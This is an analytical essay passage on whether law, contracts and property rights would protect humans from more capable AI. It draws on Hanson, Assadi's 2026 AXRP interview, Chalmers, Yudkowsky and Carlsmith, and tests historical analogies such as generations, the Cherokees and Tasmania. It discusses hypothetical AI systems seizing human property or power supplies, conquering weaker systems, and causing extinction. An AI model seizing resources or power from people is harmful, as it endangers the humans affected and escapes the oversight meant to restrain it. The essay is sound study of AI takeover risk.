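Their argument relies on the value of future trade, so it requires humans to remain useful, whereas Hanson's relies mainly on what a lawbreaker would lose. They appeal to comparative advantage. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she hires an accountant for $300 because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI system short of computer chips might likewise hire people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better itself. They concede, though, that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let humans starve. Hanson's argument doesn't require humans to have jobs, because the retirees he describes live on what they own.

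Salib and Goldstein defend rights only for systems of roughly human ability, within wide margins, whereas Hanson expected law to protect humans from vastly more capable robots. They write that if the first candidates for rights could already overpower humanity, "We are dead either way." They would also deny AI systems any right to copy or improve themselves, and any comprehensive right to privacy, although Hanson had advised minimising differences in how institutions treat humans and robots. These restrictions may be sensible precautions, but they draw the sort of legal line that Grace thought dangerous.

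### Whether AI systems would fear being next

Guive Assadi's argument is closer to Hanson's. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 podcast interview, he proposes letting AI systems with consistent long-term goals earn wages and own property. He argues that even if humans had no work to offer, they could live on land, shares and other assets, which AI systems wouldn't take because doing so would undermine property rights in general.

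He gives the example of Alaska, whose property is worth something like a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and share it out, and Alaskans could not defeat them in a war. But everyone else would then wonder who was next and have less reason to work and invest. Assadi also cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all land and factories. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent.

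The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that AI systems could distinguish those who produce something from those who don't, and rob the second group without frightening the first. The Russian example doesn't answer this objection, because the Bolsheviks took the farms and factories that produced the country's goods, while Assadi's humans produce nothing.

Assadi answers that the line between useful and useless would move. He imagines three grades of AI system, A, B and C, with A the weakest. The A systems are useful now, but they expect better systems to replace them eventually, and by then they will have savings of their own. A precedent for robbing the useless would therefore threaten them too. The C systems might feel safe, but they would employ or trade with the others, who might go on strike or demand higher wages.

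This is the best available reply to Grace's worry about a dividing line, and it fits Hanson's picture of successive generations, since each generation of machines would eventually become an older one. But it works only if AI systems keep becoming obsolete. Filan suggested that owners might upgrade old systems in ways that humans can't be upgraded. He also pointed out that the strongest systems could run more copies of themselves on hardware taken from weaker ones, which makes conquest more tempting than it would be in Alaska. Assadi replied that the weaker systems could destroy their data centre first. Filan and Assadi both thought it was an open question how easily the weaker systems could do this.

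Filan also wondered why anyone would pay to build a system that kept its own wages. Assadi suggested that developers could take a share of the wages, or train the system to hand them over. Filan replied that developers who could train it to do that could train it to do whatever they wanted, and would hardly need property rights for protection. Assadi agreed, provided they could keep that control forever. He expects the first systems to be fairly easy to align with human wishes, but thinks the values of later ones will drift. Humans would then have to rely on property rights instead of the systems' good values, whereas Hanson had recommended relying on law rather than values from the start.

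## Which past conflicts a conflict with AI would resemble

Hanson expects contracts to protect humans from AI because contracts have protected older generations from younger ones. This is an outside view, so it is only as reliable as its reference class. Hanson has changed the reference class several times, but his advice has stayed much the same.

In a 1994 essay for the futurist magazine *Extropy*, Hanson discussed ems, which he then called "uploads" and which in one of his examples run about 260 times as fast as humans. He wrote that most societies contain groups, such as short people or tall people, that could seize power if their members coordinated, but that this rarely happens. He added that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, so he advised against banishing uploads to space or the seas. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* he reused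 the passage to discuss robots in general, whose minds need not be anything like human ones.

In 2009, Hanson compared humans to immigrants and retirees choosing a country. A year later, in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he advised people to treat robots "like generic foreigners". In 2012 he compared robots to a younger generation, and by 2023 he was describing them as our descendants. Each time, he recommended shared institutions and warned against fixating on the robots' values.

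Hanson's comparisons are weaker evidence together than they might seem, because he chose all of them, and in nearly all of them the stronger side leaves the weaker one in peace. His 2010 post mentions a case that went differently. When cars replaced horses, he wrote, most horses "could not afford subsistence wages". He could answer that horses had no savings to live on, which is why he cares so much about property. Still, the example shows that he could have picked less comforting cases.

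### Similarity and causes

Yudkowsky had objected to this way of arguing for years. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 message to a mailing list, he wrote that people have an outside view when they can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing. He thought choosing analogies to support an argument was a different activity. His 2008 parable, *The Outside View's Domain*, opens with a passage from Plato in which Socrates reasons that life must come from death because waking comes from sleeping.

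Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in their 2008 debate, which they later collected. Hanson said that concepts from research on innovation and economic growth are useful for thinking about machine minds, and that in those terms the arrivals of humans, farming and industry resemble the arrival of AI. Yudkowsky replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that using the single word "singularity" for all of these "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

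He gave the example of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates. One person might reason that Socrates is human and that hemlock has killed other humans. Another might know that a chemical in hemlock disrupts the junction between nerves and muscles, and that Socrates has the kind of body in which this would happen. The second person could make the prediction without ever having seen a poisoning. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* summarises a related post in which Yudkowsky argued that things that look alike may work quite differently.

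Hanson answered in the comments that his concepts were not arbitrary, because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. Other readers thought that the hemlock example made one side look childish, and that Yudkowsky's own central concept, the "optimization process", was just as broad as Hanson's. They had a point, since nobody understands a future society of AI systems as well as chemists understand hemlock, so we have to rely on past cases to some extent.

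But Yudkowsky's example suggests a better way to use past conflicts, which is to ask why the strong spared the weak and whether the same causes would apply to AI. Hanson's record is a reason to examine causes in this way. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that the current AI boom looked like earlier ones, in which people had also been impressed by demonstrations, and that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. The booms did look alike, but his forecast looks much less plausible now.

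### How well generations fit

Hanson and his critics suggest five things that might restrain a stronger group: power shifts gradually, the groups live together, they need each other, their minds are alike, and the strong are divided among themselves. All five apply between generations. For example, parents and children usually share a home, the young need raising, and people under 40 don't organise as a group against people over 70. The young also expect to grow old, which gives them a personal interest in how society treats old people.

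In his reply to the symposium, Chalmers called the enormous gap in power between AI+ systems and humans "a disanalogy with the old/young case". Hanson answered in *When Is “Soon”?* that people many generations apart have always differed enormously in power. Their conflicts stayed manageable because each generation overlapped mainly with its neighbours, whose power was roughly comparable. If the next 300 years brought as much change as the last 100,000, and generations followed one another correspondingly faster, he saw no reason why neighbouring generations couldn't keep managing their conflicts.

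That may be true of the AI systems, but humans would not speed up with them. Fitting 100,000 years of change into 300 is a 333-fold acceleration. If a generation now takes 25 years, a new one would arrive about every four weeks, and a person with 40 years left would see more than 500 of them. That person would soon be dealing with distant descendants, who, according to Hanson, have weak incentives to respect an ancestor's wishes.

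Hanson anticipated the point about overlap. He imagined a world that still doubled its economy only every thousand years, but where a few people from each generation had their brains preserved in plastic and were revived over the next thousand generations. He asked whether this would make conflict between generations unmanageable, so that everyone now had to control the values of everyone later. It probably would not. But the revived people are in the position of humans among AI systems, and it is much less clear whether they would keep their savings. No past case shows whether they would, because nobody has lived among descendants a thousand generations away.

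Hanson also argued that "soon" means little unless one says what else is happening. He might not mind a cancer that progressed ten times faster if the search for cures went a hundred times faster. By the same reasoning, rapid AI progress is less dangerous if the means of enforcing contracts improve as quickly. Courts that used AI might keep pace, but human judges and inspectors would not. Hanson accepted that familiar institutions seem inadequate if a single machine suddenly becomes powerful enough to take over the world, but he complained that Chalmers was relying on that scenario without saying so.

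The comparison holds at first on mutual need, then weakens. Today's AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, much as children depend on parents. Later, humans may have only their property to offer. Even Assadi, who shares Hanson's faith in property rights, told AXRP that he didn't want to rely too heavily on the analogy to retirees, because people have special norms about the old.

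Whether law and trade require similar minds is harder to judge. Hanson thought in 2010 that they need only modest similarity, enough for each side to know what behaviour to expect of the other and to translate what it says. Assadi offers some support for this. He argues that respect for private property can't be an instinct AI systems would have to inherit, because hunter-gatherers generally share what they hunt and may kill a skilled hunter who persistently refuses to. But Chalmers warned that evidence drawn from human values may be of little use for understanding systems with different values.

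Hanson replies, in a passage quoted in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), that economics is robust because most of its theory describes the abstract players of game theory, not humans in particular. Such players keep a contract when they benefit from keeping it. But the theory doesn't establish whether an AI system would benefit from respecting human property, and the evidence that those who respect property generally benefit from it is about people.

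### Conquered peoples

Chalmers wrote that even if AI systems had values much like ours, it would be far from clear that they would respect our laws, as the dealings between indigenous societies and their invaders tend to show. Those dealings fit his worry about power better than relations between generations do, because the invaders were already much stronger when they arrived.

When Filan raised such cases with Assadi in the 2026 AXRP interview, Assadi said that conquerors seldom take everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and the princes of Hyderabad kept their lands until 1948, after the British had left. According to a medieval chronicle he cites, the Mongols planned to kill the inhabitants of China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead.

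These examples support Assadi's argument less than they seem to, because in both the conquerors needed the people they conquered. Assadi explains that the Spanish kept the Aztec royals because the royals made Mexico easier to govern, and the Mongols spared people who could pay taxes. His argument is meant to hold even when humans do no useful work, so he needs cases where the strong spared people who were of no use to them.

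The Cherokees are a more awkward case for both Assadi and Hanson. By Assadi's account, President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and to sell the rest, partly under coercion. The Cherokees did adopt modern agriculture and a government resembling the American one. White settlers moved onto their land anyway, and President Andrew Jackson broke the agreements and took the land. Assadi considers this irrational because it gave tribes further west good reason never to trust the United States.

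If he is right, breaking the law did have the consequences that Hanson expects to deter lawbreakers, but they didn't deter Jackson. The Cherokees had done roughly what Hanson recommends, by adopting the stronger side's institutions and making agreements with it. Assadi replies that Jackson was a racist and that AI systems need not share his attitude. That is reasonable, but it means human safety depends partly on what AI systems value, as Chalmers had said. Assadi also regards Jefferson's plan as economically rational, though unjust, so even an economically rational power might take most of what a weaker people owns.

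Filan also worried about chain reactions, since property rights are hard to restore once someone has broken them. He imagined each AI system having a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing some human property. With a hundred systems acting independently, the chance that at least one would do so is about 39 per cent. Assadi suggested that the other systems might stop it, as the United States should have stopped the settlers. Filan pointed out that the United States would have found it hard to stop its own president.

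The worst case they discussed was Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and Assadi says its small population gradually lost technologies, though historians dispute which. British settlers arrived around 1800. The Tasmanians had no central government for the settlers to negotiate with, and the two sides killed each other in scattered attacks. The colonists eventually removed the few survivors to a small island, where most of them died. Some people today descend from Tasmanian women taken by seal hunters.

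Assadi thought the Tasmanians' conflict with the British differed from a conflict with AI because the gap in technology was enormous from the start and the two peoples had never shared a property system. Filan answered that the gap between humans and AI would presumably become that large eventually. Assadi agreed, but expected humans and AI to have shared a property system for a long time by then.

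| | Older and younger generations | Tasmanians and settlers | Humans and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power shifts gradually | Yes | No | Disputed |
| They live together under shared rules | Yes | No | People share the rules; AI systems have no rights under them yet |
| They need each other | Yes | Hardly | For now |
| Their minds are alike | Yes | Yes | In part |
| The strong are divided | Yes | Yes, settlers often acted alone | Unknown |

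Similar minds and the lack of an organised campaign at the start were not enough to save the Tasmanians. Gradual change, shared rules and mutual need separate the peaceful case from the violent one, though two cases can't show which of the three matters most. All three are more likely if AI develops slowly and many systems depend on one another. Assadi puts the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement at about 5 to 10 per cent even if AI systems have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Most of that risk comes from the possibility that one system, or a tightly coordinated group, quickly outgrows the rest of the economy.

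### Whether AI systems are our descendants

Hanson later applied the comparison with generations to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's argument that powerful machines might destroy what humans value unless programmers had built them to preserve it. In his response, reprinted in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, he quotes them with "descendants" in place of "machines". He argues that their worry has little to do with AI. Values change faster when technology does, so anyone who lives through rapid change will meet more powerful successors with unfamiliar values.

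Hanson used the term "value totalitarians" for people who would slow progress until they could fix their successors' values. They would need either every team to agree on the same good values or the first successful team to stop all the others. He feared the concentration of power this would require, but still thought the option deserved consideration.

The person who reposted his comment objected that we could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our "child", but nobody would treat it as a child. Another reader thought that past generations had disagreed about comparatively small things, such as which god to worship, and never about whether to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware. Both objections are good, because swapping the words shows that Muehlhauser and Salamon's sentence also makes sense about children, not that it is as likely to be true of them.

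In a blog post in April 2023, Hanson argued that most fear of AI is really fear of the future. He reasoned that human culture is very malleable and has changed at roughly the pace of the economy. He expected that pace to rise more than fifty-fold within a century or so, which would give our descendants values very different from ours with or without AI. But he admitted that a peaceful retirement for the older minds would be "far from assured" if culture changed as much in ten years as it would in a thousand at today's rate. If fast-changing human generations would be dangerous too, comparing AI systems to a new generation is no reason to feel safe.

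Hanson's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, written for Quillette later that year, takes the idea furthest. He calls AI systems "literally our descendants" because he counts anything that shapes behaviour, including culture, as "genes", and developers are giving AI systems human tendencies towards things like friendship, music and law. He argues that natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, and that hostility to AI is therefore an evolutionary mistake. He compares this hostility to forbidding anyone to leave Earth for fear that people in space might one day outnumber those who stayed.

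In 2012 Hanson explained how an older generation could protect itself, but here he argues that it should welcome its successors. People could accept that argument and still want to survive. The fact that natural selection favors something also doesn't give anyone a reason to want it. Hanson grants that taking sides might make sense once both groups exist, and people alive today may well live alongside powerful AI.

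The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined these arguments in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. As he reconstructs them, people fear AI systems more than future humans because they think AI systems are more likely to kill people and seize property, and more likely to create a worthless future. Hanson denies both claims and concludes that the extra fear is prejudice. He expects AI systems to behave much like humans because developers will shape them for human jobs, and because legal and social incentives will restrain them as they restrain people.

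Carlsmith finds this under-argued, because a system trained to fit into the economy could do its job well without valuing what humans value. He also thinks Hanson is too quick to assume that the law will still bind AI systems once they hold most of the "hard power", the means of physical force. Fear of a different group is sometimes prejudice, but it makes sense to fear someone who is different because he likes to murder.

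Carlsmith takes Hanson's point about human values more seriously. If those values drift through chance and competition, future humans might create a world that people today would find worthless, even after full reflection. Carlsmith says that someone who cares about the future should then want more control over it, which is the opposite of what Hanson recommends. But the idea of controlling future people's values makes Carlsmith uncomfortable, and he thinks those who want to control AI's values should feel some of the same discomfort. One response is that Aristotle would have been glad that later generations abolished slavery if someone had explained to him why it is wrong. Hanson can't easily give this response, because he doubts that reason had much to do with such changes.

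A reader of Carlsmith's essay thought Carlsmith had missed part of Hanson's case. Clever people could defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't see themselves as a group and would gain little by doing so. AI systems might likewise be on different sides in most conflicts. Another reader replied that if few of the systems had good values, the result for humans could be much the same even without a coalition. The colonization of Tasmania supports this reply, since many settlers acting separately did most of the damage. Divided AI systems would be less likely to plan a conquest, but humans would also need some of the systems to defend them.

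### How present AI systems treat rules

Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so Hanson was right that AI systems would take in a great deal of human culture, but that doesn't settle whether they act on it. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he wrote that AI companies and their customers roughly choose the systems' values, and keep checking them by testing the systems in unusual situations. Readers disagreed about this. One thought that developers had no technique that came close to choosing a system's values. Another answered that GPT-4 plainly behaved better than the raw model reportedly had before OpenAI trained it with human feedback, and doubted that the good behaviour was a pretence. A third warned that good values might not carry over once systems became capable in settings far from those of their training. In 2026 Assadi told AXRP that alignment, the effort to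 give AI systems the intended values, was basically working, and that he saw no reason for it to stop working soon.

Even if Assadi is right, good behaviour today is evidence only about AI systems' dispositions in the settings where people have observed them. It can't answer Carlsmith's objection about hard power, because no present system holds most of the hard power. It is also poor evidence about Hanson's proposal. Present AI systems own nothing, have no contracts to lose and can't expect to be the next victims of a precedent they set, so the incentives he relies on are missing. Their good behaviour comes from training rather than fear of what happens when contracts unravel, and their bad behaviour doesn't refute him. A fairer test would need AI systems that hold property over long periods, deal with one another repeatedly and have a real opportunity to rob someone weaker.
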